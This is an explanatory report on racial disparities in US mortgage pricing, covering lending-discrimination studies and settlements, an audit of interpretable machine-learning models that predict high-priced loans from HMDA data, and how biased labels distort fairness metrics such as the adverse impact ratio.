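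### Why the two studies disagree

Bhutta and Hizmo were responding to early drafts of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues, whose data did not directly show discount points. Bhutta and Hizmo's results suggest that discount points could account for rate gaps of a few basis points. But they studied FHA loans, and lenders may price conventional loans differently.

There is some evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more than white borrowers. Popick, a researcher at the FDIC, used the expanded HMDA data to study rates and upfront costs together. According to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*, Black and Hispanic borrowers with conventional purchase loans paid rates about 6 basis points higher than white borrowers. They also paid more in points, although they received larger lender credits. Combining rates and upfront costs, Popick estimated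 that Black borrowers paid $1,583 more for a conventional purchase loan than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers $1,725 more. For FHA loans, the differences were only about $541 for Black borrowers and $26 for Hispanic borrowers.

According to CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022), these figures count 30 years of payments on a $200,000 loan, discounted to present value. Counting all 30 years makes the figures larger than what most borrowers will pay. If the interest and discount rates are both 4 percent, an extra 6 basis points costs about $1,450 over 30 years but about $690 if the borrower pays off the loan after seven. Even so, Popick's results make it unlikely that points explain the whole gap for conventional loans.

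The studies also define discrimination differently, so their conclusions could both be correct for the same lender. Bartlett and colleagues interpret the law as forbidding lenders to charge minority borrowers more because of anything unrelated to creditworthiness, whether or not the lender noticed anyone's race. Bhutta and Hizmo ask whether a lender offered different terms to similar people, which is closer to disparate treatment.

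Suppose investors pay a lender an extra $4,000 for a high-rate loan, and the lender passes on $3,000 of it as a credit to any borrower who chooses that rate. Everyone gets the same offer, but the lender earns $1,000 more from each borrower who takes it. If Black borrowers take it more often, the lender makes more money from them. Bhutta and Hizmo found a small effect of this kind, about $130 on a $175,000 loan. The figure rises to about $330 without the control for the lender, because Black borrowers also tended to use more expensive lenders.

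The reason minority borrowers chose higher rates also matters. Bhutta and Hizmo think the most likely reason is that they had less cash or wanted to keep more of it, but they have little evidence for this. In their data, 41 percent of Black borrowers and 43 percent of white borrowers had enough savings to cover at least three months of payments. They acknowledge that they can't rule out steering by loan officers.

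### How discretion led to price gaps

Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, the people who sold loans had much more control over the price. In a complaint against Plaza, a lender that worked through brokers, the Department of Justice (2013) describes pricing in two steps. First, the lender issued a daily rate sheet with a "par" rate that depended on the borrower's credit and the type of loan. If the borrower accepted a rate above par, the lender paid the broker a bonus called a yield spread premium. Then the broker added its own fees, with no lender guidance on how much to charge.

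This gives an analyst a simple way to separate risk from discretion. Suppose the rate sheet lists a par rate of 6.50 percent for a borrower, and the broker sells the loan at 7.00 percent with an added fee of $3,000. The lender has already adjusted the 6.50 percent for risk. The extra half percentage point and the $3,000 depend on the broker, so a racial gap in those amounts is much harder to justify than a gap in the final rate.

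In 2011 Countrywide, by then part of Bank of America, agreed to pay $335 million to settle discrimination claims about its loans from 2004 through 2008. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Reaches $335 Million Settlement to Resolve Allegations of Lending Discrimination*, the company set rates and fees based on borrowers' credit, then let its loan officers and brokers change them. The government alleged that more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more as a result, and that Countrywide knew about the gaps but did not impose meaningful limits. The settlement averages less than $1,700 per borrower. Mortgage News Daily's *Countrywide/BOA to Reimburse Minority Borrowers $335 Million* reports that investigators used data on more than 2.5 million loans, including borrowers' creditworthiness, and that two-thirds of the borrowers they identified were Latino.

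Wells Fargo settled similar claims for $175 million in 2012. The Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Wells Fargo Bank, NA* (2012), drew on more than 2.7 million loans. It alleged that about 30,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers who came through brokers paid higher fees and costs because of their race or national origin. It also alleged that the bank placed about 4,000 others in subprime loans, which are meant for people with weak credit, while similar white borrowers got prime loans.

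To support the steering claim, the government compared borrowers with strong applications: a credit score of at least 680, a DTI of at most 45 percent, an LTV of at most 80 percent and no bankruptcy. Among them, Black applicants were more than four times as likely as white applicants to get a subprime loan, and Hispanic applicants were more than three times as likely. These categories are broad, and a full regression would adjust for more, but it is hard to see how finer adjustments could explain a fourfold difference among people who all had good credit by the government's definition.

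According to the complaint, loan officers also had a financial motive to keep customers in subprime loans. In 2004 and 2005, a loan officer in the subprime division earned between 0.95 and 1.80 percent of the loan amount for making a subprime loan, but only 0.50 percent for referring the customer to the prime division. On a $200,000 loan, that was $1,900 to $3,600 for a subprime loan and $1,000 for a referral. Wells Fargo had a screening tool that was meant to identify borrowers who qualified for prime loans, but the subprime staff entered the data themselves. The government alleged that senior managers knew the staff were manipulating it.

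Both lenders settled, so no court ruled on these claims after a trial. The alleged overcharge per loan could be modest even where the alleged pattern was nationwide. In a 2010 case against a lending arm of the insurer AIG, the government alleged that Black borrowers paid broker fees 20 basis points higher on average, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which is $400 on a $200,000 loan.

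### Price gaps since the crisis

New rules after the financial crisis stopped brokers and loan officers from raising their own pay by selling higher rates. Bhutta and Hizmo cite two studies that suggest how much lending may have changed. In one, which used a sample of about 1,500 FHA loans from 2002, borrowers who accepted higher rates got almost nothing back in lower upfront costs. The other found that brokers before the crisis earned more from Black and Hispanic borrowers than from white ones, by nearly 1 percent of the loan amount. In 2014 and 2015, the comparable gap in lenders' revenue was less than a tenth as large.

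Borrowers' costs still vary a lot for reasons that have little to do with credit. Among FHA borrowers who paid no points, the 90th percentile interest rate was 45 basis points above the 10th, after adjustments for credit score, location and timing. That spread is far larger than the average racial gap in any of these studies, so a lender with large racial gaps could easily go unnoticed in national averages.

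Rate disparities appear to have declined further in more recent data. *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities, 2000–2023*, by FHFA, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, examines whether spending by lenders could explain the decline. Between 2021 and 2023, the Justice Department settled ten redlining cases, which provided about $20 million a year to reduce borrowing costs in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. FHFA estimates that lowering rates by one basis point for all 456,000 people who borrowed in such neighborhoods in 2023 would have cost about $68 million. The settlement money could therefore have lowered the average rate there by only about 0.3 basis points.

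## Training and auditing a model that predicts high-priced loans

The tests so far examined past lending decisions. A credit model can affect thousands of future decisions, so developers try to measure its effect on each group before a lender uses it. Gill, Hall, Montgomery and Schmidt (2020) did this with HMDA data in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*. The paper is meant as a template for other developers. It uses free software and public records, and it reports enough numbers for a reader to check the audit by hand.

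### The loans, the label and the inputs

Gill and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 loans from a fairly uniform group of consumer mortgages made in 2018. Their models predicted whether a loan was high-priced, using the usual cutoff of 1.5 percentage points. They trained the models on 160,338 loans and kept the other 39,662 for testing. A model can fit the quirks of its training loans, so only loans left out of training give a fair measure of its accuracy.

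The models had ten inputs, including LTV, DTI, property value, loan amount, income, the length of any introductory rate period, and yes-or-no flags for facts such as the loan's term. The authors used race and sex only for the audit, not as inputs. The models also had no credit scores, which the public file omits.

The sample contains only originated loans, so the models can't predict denials. A favorable prediction means only that a loan's price is probably below the cutoff and doesn't indicate whether the borrower will repay.

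### Boosted trees with monotonic constraints

The first model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts loans with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the LTV is above 80 percent, and assigns a number to each resulting group. The software builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a loan, it adds up the loan's numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability.

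Suppose a tiny model has two trees and starts from −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10 percent. The first tree adds 0.5 if the LTV is above 80 percent and subtracts 0.3 if it isn't. The second adds 0.4 if the DTI is above 43 percent and subtracts 0.2 if it isn't. For a loan with an LTV of 95 percent and a DTI of 45 percent,

$$-2.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = -1.3, \qquad P(\text{high-priced}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.3}} \approx 0.21$$

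The model can learn implausible patterns where it has little training data. If only a few training loans had a DTI of 48 percent, and they happened not to be high-priced, the model could predict a lower probability of a high price for a borrower who took on more debt. A *monotonic constraint* prevents this by letting the predicted probability only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. The developer chooses the direction in advance. Gill and colleagues let the probability only rise with LTV and DTI, and only fall with income and with the flag for the loan's term.

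The software enforces the constraint as it builds each tree. It rejects any split that would give the high-DTI side a lower number than the low-DTI side. It also uses the midpoint of the two numbers to limit later splits in the same tree. The second tree in the example has the numbers −0.2 and 0.4, whose midpoint is 0.1. If the software splits either group again by DTI, the new numbers must be at most 0.1 in the low-DTI group and at least 0.1 in the high-DTI group. Each tree's score therefore never falls as DTI rises, and neither does the sum of the scores.

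A pattern that constraints block in one input may show up in another that has no constraint. Gill and colleagues put no constraint on property value. When they varied it for individual loans and held the other inputs fixed, some borrowers' predictions went up and down erratically. A plot of only the average prediction would have hidden this, because the average rose steadily. They suggest that the blocked pattern moving to property value and overfitting are both possible explanations.

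### The explainable neural network

The second model is an explainable neural network, a type of neural network simple enough to draw. It has the form

$$g(x) = \mu_0 + \sum_{k} \gamma_k \, n_k\!\left(\sum_j \beta_{k,j}\, x_j\right)$$

The model first computes several weighted sums of the inputs $x_j$, with weights $\beta_{k,j}$. It passes each sum through a separate small neural network, $n_k$. Because $n_k$ turns one number into another, an analyst can plot it as a curve. The model then multiplies each network's output by a weight $\gamma_k$ and adds the products to a constant, $\mu_0$.

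During training, a penalty pushes unneeded weights toward zero, so that each curve ideally depends on only a few inputs. Seven of the mortgage model's ten small networks substantially influenced the output. One depended almost entirely on income, and another mostly on LTV and the introductory rate period.

An ordinary neural network repeatedly mixes all its inputs, which makes plots like these impossible. The restricted version still takes some expertise to interpret, and Gill and colleagues warn that its results are highly sensitive to the random starting weights.

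### Accuracy when one loan in ten is high-priced

The authors also trained an unconstrained version of each model for comparison. The table gives the results on the test loans. *Sensitivity* is the share of high-priced loans that a model flags as high-priced, and *specificity* is the share of other loans that it does not flag. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
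|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, unconstrained | 79.5% | 0.828 | 63.4% | 81.3% | 27% |
| Boosting, monotonic | 76.5% | 0.814 | 68.4% | 77.3% | 25% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 86.5% | 0.871 | 62.4% | 89.1% | 39% |
| Neural network, explainable | 86.9% | 0.868 | 59.4% | 89.8% | 39% |

The constraints cost little. They lowered the AUC, explained below, by 0.014 for boosting and 0.003 for the neural network.

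An accuracy of 87 percent looks good until one knows how many loans were high-priced. That share, $\pi$, follows from the table, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of loans of each kind:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

$$\pi = \frac{\text{specificity} - \text{accuracy}}{\text{specificity} - \text{sensitivity}}$$

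For the explainable network, this gives $(0.898-0.869)/(0.898-0.594)$, or 9.5 percent. The other three models give between 9.0 and 10.1 percent, and the differences are due to rounding. About one loan in ten was high-priced, so a rule that labeled every loan as not high-priced would be about 90 percent accurate, more accurate than any of the four trained models.

Always answering "no" makes fewer mistakes in total but finds no high-priced loans, so the trained models still have some value. Out of 1,000 loans, 100 of them high-priced, the explainable network flags about 59 of the high-priced loans and 92 of the other 900. Its *precision*, the share of flagged loans that really are high-priced, is 59 out of 151, or 39 percent, which is about four times what an analyst would get by picking loans at random.

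The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks loans:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a random high-priced loan} > \text{score of a random other loan})$$

The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-priced loan above a randomly chosen loan that isn't high-priced, with ties counted as half. The explainable network ranks such a pair correctly 87 percent of the time. A model that gives every loan the same answer has an AUC of 0.5, even though its accuracy can be high when few loans are high-priced. The AUC also doesn't depend on the cutoff for flagging a loan. But a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms, so an analyst also needs to know what share of the flagged loans are high-priced. The monotonic boosting model has an AUC of 0.814, yet three out of four loans it flags are not high-priced.

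*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) gives a more recent example with HMDA data and a different target, whether the lender denied the application. Lenders denied about 18.4 percent of applications, so predicting approval for every application would be almost 82 percent accurate. The paper reports AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all possible cutoffs. Gradient boosting did best, with an AUC of 0.74 and a precision-recall area of 0.42, compared with about 0.50 and 0.18 for a random ranking.

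### Explaining a score with Shapley values

A lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. If a model made the decision, many developers use Shapley values to work out which inputs lowered the applicant's score. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players.

Suppose the average loan has a predicted probability of 10 percent and one borrower's loan has 22 percent. Assume that the model uses only LTV and DTI. The developer estimates what the prediction would be with only some of the borrower's inputs known:

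| Known inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| LTV only | 16% |
| DTI only | 13% |
| Both | 22% |

Adding LTV first raises the prediction by 6 points, and adding it second raises it by 9, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 7.5 points. For DTI the two increases are 3 and 6 points, which average 4.5. The two Shapley values add up to the 12-point difference between this borrower's prediction and the average prediction.

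With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(P-|S|-1)!}{P!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{j\}) - g(S)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over every set of inputs that excludes $j$, and $g(S)$ is the prediction with only the inputs in $S$ known. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible subsets, so software uses shortcuts. Gill and colleagues used a method that exploits the structure of the trees and an approximate method for the neural network.

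Averaging the size of each input's values over all the loans shows which inputs matter most. The boosting model relied most on LTV, perhaps too much in the authors' view. The neural network relied less on LTV and DTI, and more on income, property value and loan amount.

Shapley values explain a model's output, not why a loan was expensive. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall and colleagues, 2021) warns that two similar models, or one model before and after retraining, can produce different explanations for the same customer. The problem is worse when inputs are correlated. In mortgage data, the loan-to-value ratio is roughly the loan amount divided by the property value, so how the method divides a prediction among these three inputs is partly arbitrary. Hall and colleagues suggest treating such inputs as one group, which would also make the notice to the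 applicant easier to understand.

### Four measures of disparity

The audit measures how the scores affect different groups. Gill and colleagues counted a prediction as favorable if the predicted probability of a high-priced loan was 0.20 or less. Let $p_P$ be the share of the protected group with a favorable prediction and $p_C$ the corresponding share of the control group. The first two measures compare these shares.

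The *adverse impact ratio* (AIR) divides one by the other, so 1 means equal rates and lower values mean a larger disadvantage:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{p_P}{p_C}$$

The *marginal effect* is the gap in percentage points:

$$\text{ME} = 100 \times (p_C - p_P)$$

The *standardized mean difference* uses the scores themselves, without a cutoff. It divides the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores:

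$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{s}_P - \bar{s}_C}{\sigma}$$

By a common convention from psychology, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Analysts calculate $\sigma$ in several ways, so they should state which one they used.

The *false positive ratio* compares mistakes. A false positive here is a loan that the model flags although it was not high-priced:

$$\text{FPR ratio} = \frac{\text{FPR}_P}{\text{FPR}_C}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{flagged loans that were not high-priced}}{\text{all loans that were not high-priced}}$$

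Machine-learning researchers often focus on error rates like this one, but Hall and colleagues write that US regulators and courts have mostly looked at gaps in favorable outcomes. They caution that a lender that picks a model for its balanced error rates may end up with a larger gap in outcomes.

Unlike the regressions for denials and prices, these measures do not control for borrowers' finances, so the audit tests for disparate impact. Such controls would be pointless for a model without race as an input, because controlling for all ten inputs would remove the racial gap by construction.

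### Recomputing the audit

| | Black and white borrowers: boosting | Black and white borrowers: neural network | Women and men: boosting | Women and men: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Marginal effect | 18.3 points | 21.4 points | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| FPR, protected group | 31.5% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
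| FPR, control group | 15.0% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 13.1% |
| FPR ratio | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.15 | 1.21 |

"Boosting" is the monotonic model and "neural network" the explainable one. The AIR and the marginal effect together reveal the underlying rates. For Black and white borrowers under the boosting model, $p_P = 0.776\,p_C$ and $p_C - p_P = 0.183$, so

$$p_C = \frac{0.183}{1 - 0.776} \approx 0.817, \qquad p_P \approx 0.634$$

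The model gave a favorable prediction to about 82 percent of white borrowers and 63 percent of Black borrowers. Under the same steps, the neural network gave one to 83 percent of white borrowers and 62 percent of Black borrowers.

The test sample had 2,608 Black borrowers and 28,361 white borrowers. The significance test from the denial analysis gives

$$z = \frac{0.183}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.634 \times 0.366}{2{,}608} + \dfrac{0.817 \times 0.183}{28{,}361}}} \approx 19$$

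For the neural network, $z$ is about 22. Chance can't plausibly explain either gap.

Gill and colleagues describe the neural network's result as Black borrowers receiving high-priced loans "21.4% more frequently" than white borrowers, but the figure is a gap of 21.4 percentage points. The network predicted high-priced loans for about 38 percent of Black borrowers and 17 percent of white borrowers, or about 130 percent more frequently for Black borrowers. These rates are based on predictions at a chosen cutoff, not on loans that borrowers received.

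Which model is fairer depends on the measure. For Black borrowers, the neural network does worse than the boosting model on the AIR, the marginal effect and the false positive ratio, even though its false positive rate for them is lower (29.5 percent against 31.5 percent). The ratio is worse because the rate for white borrowers fell proportionally more. For women, the neural network has a better AIR and marginal effect but a worse standardized mean difference and false positive ratio. An analyst should choose the main measure before comparing the models, because it is easy afterward to pick a measure that favors the preferred model.

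### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark for the AIR is 0.80. Both models score below it for Black borrowers and well above it for women. Gill and colleagues conclude that the results for Black borrowers would typically warrant further review, while those for women probably would not.

This "four-fifths rule" comes from employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which told employers how the government would judge hiring tests. If one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of another's, the agencies would generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim recount in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies called it a rule of thumb. Courts have generally declined to treat it as a legal test. According to Raghavan and Kim, an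 employer with a ratio below 0.80 has not necessarily caused a disparate impact, and one with a higher ratio may still have done so.

The ratio ignores sample size. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have indicated discrimination against men. The $z$ statistics for the difference in hiring rates are 1.6 at the first firm and 0.5 at the second, both below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

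Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since a large enough sample makes almost any gap significant. The 4.1-point gap between women and men under the boosting model has a $z$ of about 7, although the AIR is 0.948. Courts therefore tend to consider both a gap's size and its statistical significance.

A $z$ of 19 rules out equal rates for Black and white borrowers, but it doesn't test whether the true AIR is below the 0.80 benchmark. The 95 percent confidence interval for the boosting model's AIR runs from about 0.75 to just under 0.80. The model would have met the benchmark if about 51 more of the 2,608 Black borrowers had received favorable predictions. The neural network's interval, 0.72 to 0.77, is more clearly below the benchmark.

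The Guidelines may soon be withdrawn. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that they reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, and the department said they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from federal hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind its part. Its agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

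All of this concerns employment. A lender can still calculate the ratio and use 0.80 as an internal warning level, but a ratio of 0.80 or higher was never a safe harbor in lending.

### Favorable or unfavorable outcomes

The AIR compares rates of favorable predictions, and the disparity looks larger if the analyst compares unfavorable ones instead. The boosting model flagged 36.6 percent of Black borrowers and 18.3 percent of white borrowers, so Black borrowers were twice as likely to get an unfavorable prediction and 78 percent as likely to get a favorable one.

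The choice matters most when unfavorable outcomes are rare. In the 2018 and 2019 data, lenders nationally denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. These rates give an AIR of 82/92, or 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule even though lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often.

The high-priced loans themselves show the same thing. The audit figures are enough to work out how many borrowers in each group really had one. If $a$ is a group's accuracy, $u$ the share of the group that the model flags and $f$ its false positive rate, then

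$$1 - \pi = \frac{a - u}{1 - 2f}$$

The boosting model's accuracy was 65.4 percent for Black borrowers and 81.7 percent for white borrowers. The formula gives

$$\text{Black: } \frac{0.654 - 0.366}{1 - 0.630} \approx 0.78, \qquad \text{white: } \frac{0.817 - 0.183}{1 - 0.300} \approx 0.91$$

About 22 percent of Black borrowers and 9 percent of white borrowers had high-priced loans, and the neural network's figures imply the same shares. A perfect model would flag exactly these borrowers. It would flag Black borrowers about 2.4 times as often as white borrowers, yet its AIR would be 0.86, which is above 0.80.

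The real models have a lower AIR partly because the 0.20 cutoff flags many more borrowers than had high-priced loans. The boosting model flagged 37 percent of Black borrowers, though only 22 percent had high-priced loans, and 18 percent of white borrowers, though only 9 percent did.

### Moving the cutoff

A developer can change the AIR without retraining the model by moving the cutoff. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width on some suitable scale, the boosting model's rates at the 0.20 cutoff imply that the two groups' average scores are 0.56 standard deviations apart. The other rows show what would happen at stricter and looser cutoffs under the same assumption.

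| Cutoff | White, favorable | Black, favorable | AIR | Gap | Ratio of unfavorable rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter | 50% | 29% | 0.57 | 21 points | 1.4 |
| 0.20, as in the audit | 82% | 63% | 0.78 | 18 points | 2.0 |
| Looser | 90% | 76% | 0.85 | 14 points | 2.4 |
| Looser still | 95% | 86% | 0.91 | 9 points | 2.8 |
| Very loose | 99% | 96% | 0.97 | 3 points | 3.9 |

The model ranks the borrowers in the same order in every row. As the cutoff loosens, the AIR improves from a clear failure to near equality, while the ratio of unfavorable rates steadily worsens. A lender could pass the four-fifths rule by flagging fewer people. That would help the borrowers it no longer flags, but Black borrowers would make up a growing share of those still flagged.

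Raghavan and Kim make the same point about hiring. An employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that hires 90 percent of white applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is half a point.

The cutoff also complicates comparisons within a single paper. Gill and colleagues measured accuracy, sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff that best balanced precision and sensitivity for each model, but used 0.20 for both models in the audit. Of the loans that weren't high-priced, the neural network wrongly flagged 10.2 percent at the first cutoff. At 0.20, it wrongly flagged 12.0 percent of such loans to white borrowers and 29.5 percent of those to Black borrowers. The accuracy of 86.9 percent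 and the AIR of 0.743 come from different cutoffs, so a lender could not get both by using just one.

An audit should use the cutoff that the lender will apply and also show the results at nearby cutoffs. Some lenders have no single cutoff because they sort scores into several price tiers or give them to an underwriter as one factor among many. For these lenders, it makes more sense to compare the resulting prices or final decisions, since a test at one arbitrary cutoff could miss most of the harm.

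## Why high-priced status is a poor target for a credit model

The audit measured how a model's predictions differ by race but did not examine the high-priced label itself. Lenders usually want a credit model to estimate something about the applicant, such as the risk of default, but the label records what a lender charged for a particular loan. A model can predict the label accurately and still be a bad guide to who should get credit, or at what price.

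### Past pricing in the label

*Getting Fairness Right* (2020) distinguishes labels that record facts, such as whether a borrower repaid, from labels that record human decisions and may therefore contain bias. A loan's price is the second kind of label, because the lender sets it.

In a small simulated population, a lender makes 1,000 loans to Black borrowers and 1,000 to white borrowers, and both groups have the same mix of risk. In each group, the lender's rate sheet sets a rate spread of 1.8 percentage points for 100 risky borrowers, 1.4 for 200 middling borrowers, and 0.8 for 700 safe borrowers. Loan officers then add 0.2 points to every Black borrower's rate. This raises the middling Black borrowers' spread to 1.6 points, above the usual 1.5-point cutoff for a high-priced loan.

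A developer trains a model on these loans, using each borrower's risk tier and neighborhood but not race. Neighborhood is unrelated to risk, but 80 percent of Black borrowers live on the east side of town and 80 percent of white borrowers live on the west side. The middling borrowers on the east side are 160 Black borrowers with high-priced loans and 40 white borrowers without them, so the model estimates an 80 percent chance that each of them has a high-priced loan. For middling borrowers on the west side, it estimates 20 percent. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the model flags all risky borrowers, wherever they live, and all middling borrowers on the east side.

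| | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| High-priced according to the rate sheet | 100 | 100 |
| High-priced after the markup (the label) | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 260 | 140 |

The model is 96 percent accurate and has an AUC of 0.99, but it flags Black borrowers almost twice as often as white borrowers with the same risk. It also flags 40 white borrowers because they live on the east side, though nobody overcharged them. If the lender used these scores to set prices, the markup would continue even after the loan officers who started it had left.

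A markup of 0.2 points is much larger than the average gaps in recent data, but small gaps can affect which loans are labeled high-priced when many loans are near the cutoff, as FHA loans were in 2014.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much biased labels matter on real data. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable training labels to unfavorable, then tested the models on unaltered labels. The last three columns give the percentage-point gap between groups in the share of truly favorable cases that the model recognized.

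| Dataset and groups compared | AUC for predicting the group from the inputs | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), by sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| German Credit, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

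Flipped labels did the most harm when the other inputs revealed group membership, as neighborhood does in the simulated example. Removing the entire disadvantaged group from the training data without changing any labels usually changed the gap much less. Training on more loans to Black borrowers is therefore unlikely to fix a model whose label is biased.

An analyst can look for this bias with the Peters-Belson method, which involves training a model on white borrowers only and then applying it to Black borrowers. In the simulation, such a model learns that only risky borrowers have high-priced loans. It predicts 100 high-priced loans among Black borrowers. They actually have 200 more, exactly the number that the markup created. With public HMDA data, this excess is harder to interpret because some of it may reflect credit scores.

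Ceccon and colleagues propose another check, the *separation difference*. It is high when a model is worse at telling favorable from unfavorable outcomes in the disadvantaged group, as it would be if that group's labels contained random errors. This check would miss the simulated markup, for which the separation difference is about −0.015. The markup changes the label of every middling Black borrower, so the model can easily predict the changed labels.

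The best remedy is to replace the label. A lender that kept its rate sheets can calculate each borrower's spread without the markup and train on that. Outsiders can't do this, but *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) offers a way to correct the training data instead. The correction depends on the paper's assumption that unbiased labels exist and that a biased decision-maker, who otherwise meant to be accurate, altered them.

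### Equal error rates against a biased label

Many fairness tests ask whether a model makes mistakes equally often for each group. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that these tests treat the recorded labels as the truth, and that researchers rarely measure whether the labels are biased. In the simulation, the choice of label reverses the result:

| False positive rate | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
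|---|---|---|
| Against the recorded label | 0 of 700 (0%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| Against the rate sheet | 160 of 900 (17.8%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |

The model seems to favor Black borrowers when judged by the recorded label, but it wrongly flags them four times as often when its predictions are checked against the rate sheet.

A model that copied the recorded label perfectly would make no errors for either group and would pass any test of equal error rates. It would also flag 300 Black borrowers and 100 white borrowers, although each group has 100 risky borrowers. A model unaffected by the markup would flag only the risky borrowers. It would fail the test because it would be counted as missing 200 of the 300 recorded high-priced loans to Black borrowers and none of those to white borrowers. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) also found in experiments that even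 the best possible classifier had unequal error rates when label errors were more common in one group.

Forcing a model to have equal error rates across groups doesn't solve this. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the second group's are wrong. A classifier trained to meet the constraint finds half of the recorded positive cases in each group. By the true labels, it finds half in the first group and two-thirds in the second.

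Comparisons of outcomes, such as the adverse impact ratio (AIR), are more reliable because they don't use the label to define errors. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested several fairness measures on 14 datasets and found that even small amounts of bias in the data could make a result meaningless, but that comparisons of favorable outcomes were more robust. In the simulation, the AIR is 74/86, or 0.86, which correctly shows that the protected group is at a disadvantage but would still pass the four-fifths rule.

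An analyst who has to use error rates can calculate how wrong the labels would need to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this approach for models that predict arrests as a stand-in for crimes. It also works for the mortgage audit by Gill and colleagues. Their figures imply that the monotonic boosting model missed about 45 percent of high-priced loans to Black borrowers and about 50 percent of those to white borrowers. Suppose that 4 percent of all Black borrowers have the label only because of an unfair markup:

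- **If the model flagged none of these borrowers,** it missed only about 33 percent of the Black borrowers whose loans were rightly labeled high-priced.
- **If it flagged all of them,** it missed about 55 percent.

So the audit can't establish which group has the higher miss rate. The conclusion about false positives is more reliable, because the ratio between the groups' false positive rates, reported as 2.10, would be between 2.0 and 2.3.

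### Denied applicants have no label

A denied applicant never gets a price, so a model of high-priced status learns only from people whom lenders approved. In 2023, denial rates for conventional first mortgages for home purchases were 16.6 percent for Black applicants, 12.0 percent for Hispanic white applicants, 9.0 percent for Asian applicants and 5.8 percent for non-Hispanic white applicants (*Hidden in the Reasons*, 2026). Lenders denied 22.0 percent of applications for FHA loans in 2025 (Bhatia, *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025*, 2026). The data also leave out would-be buyers who see that they can't afford a home and never apply, according to NCRC (2026).

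The missing prices create more uncertainty for some groups than for others. Suppose that 10 percent of Black borrowers and 10 percent of non-Hispanic white borrowers have high-priced loans, and that every approval in the 2023 data led to a loan. If lenders had approved everyone, the high-priced share would have been between 8.3 and 24.9 percent for Black applicants and between 9.4 and 15.2 percent for non-Hispanic white applicants.

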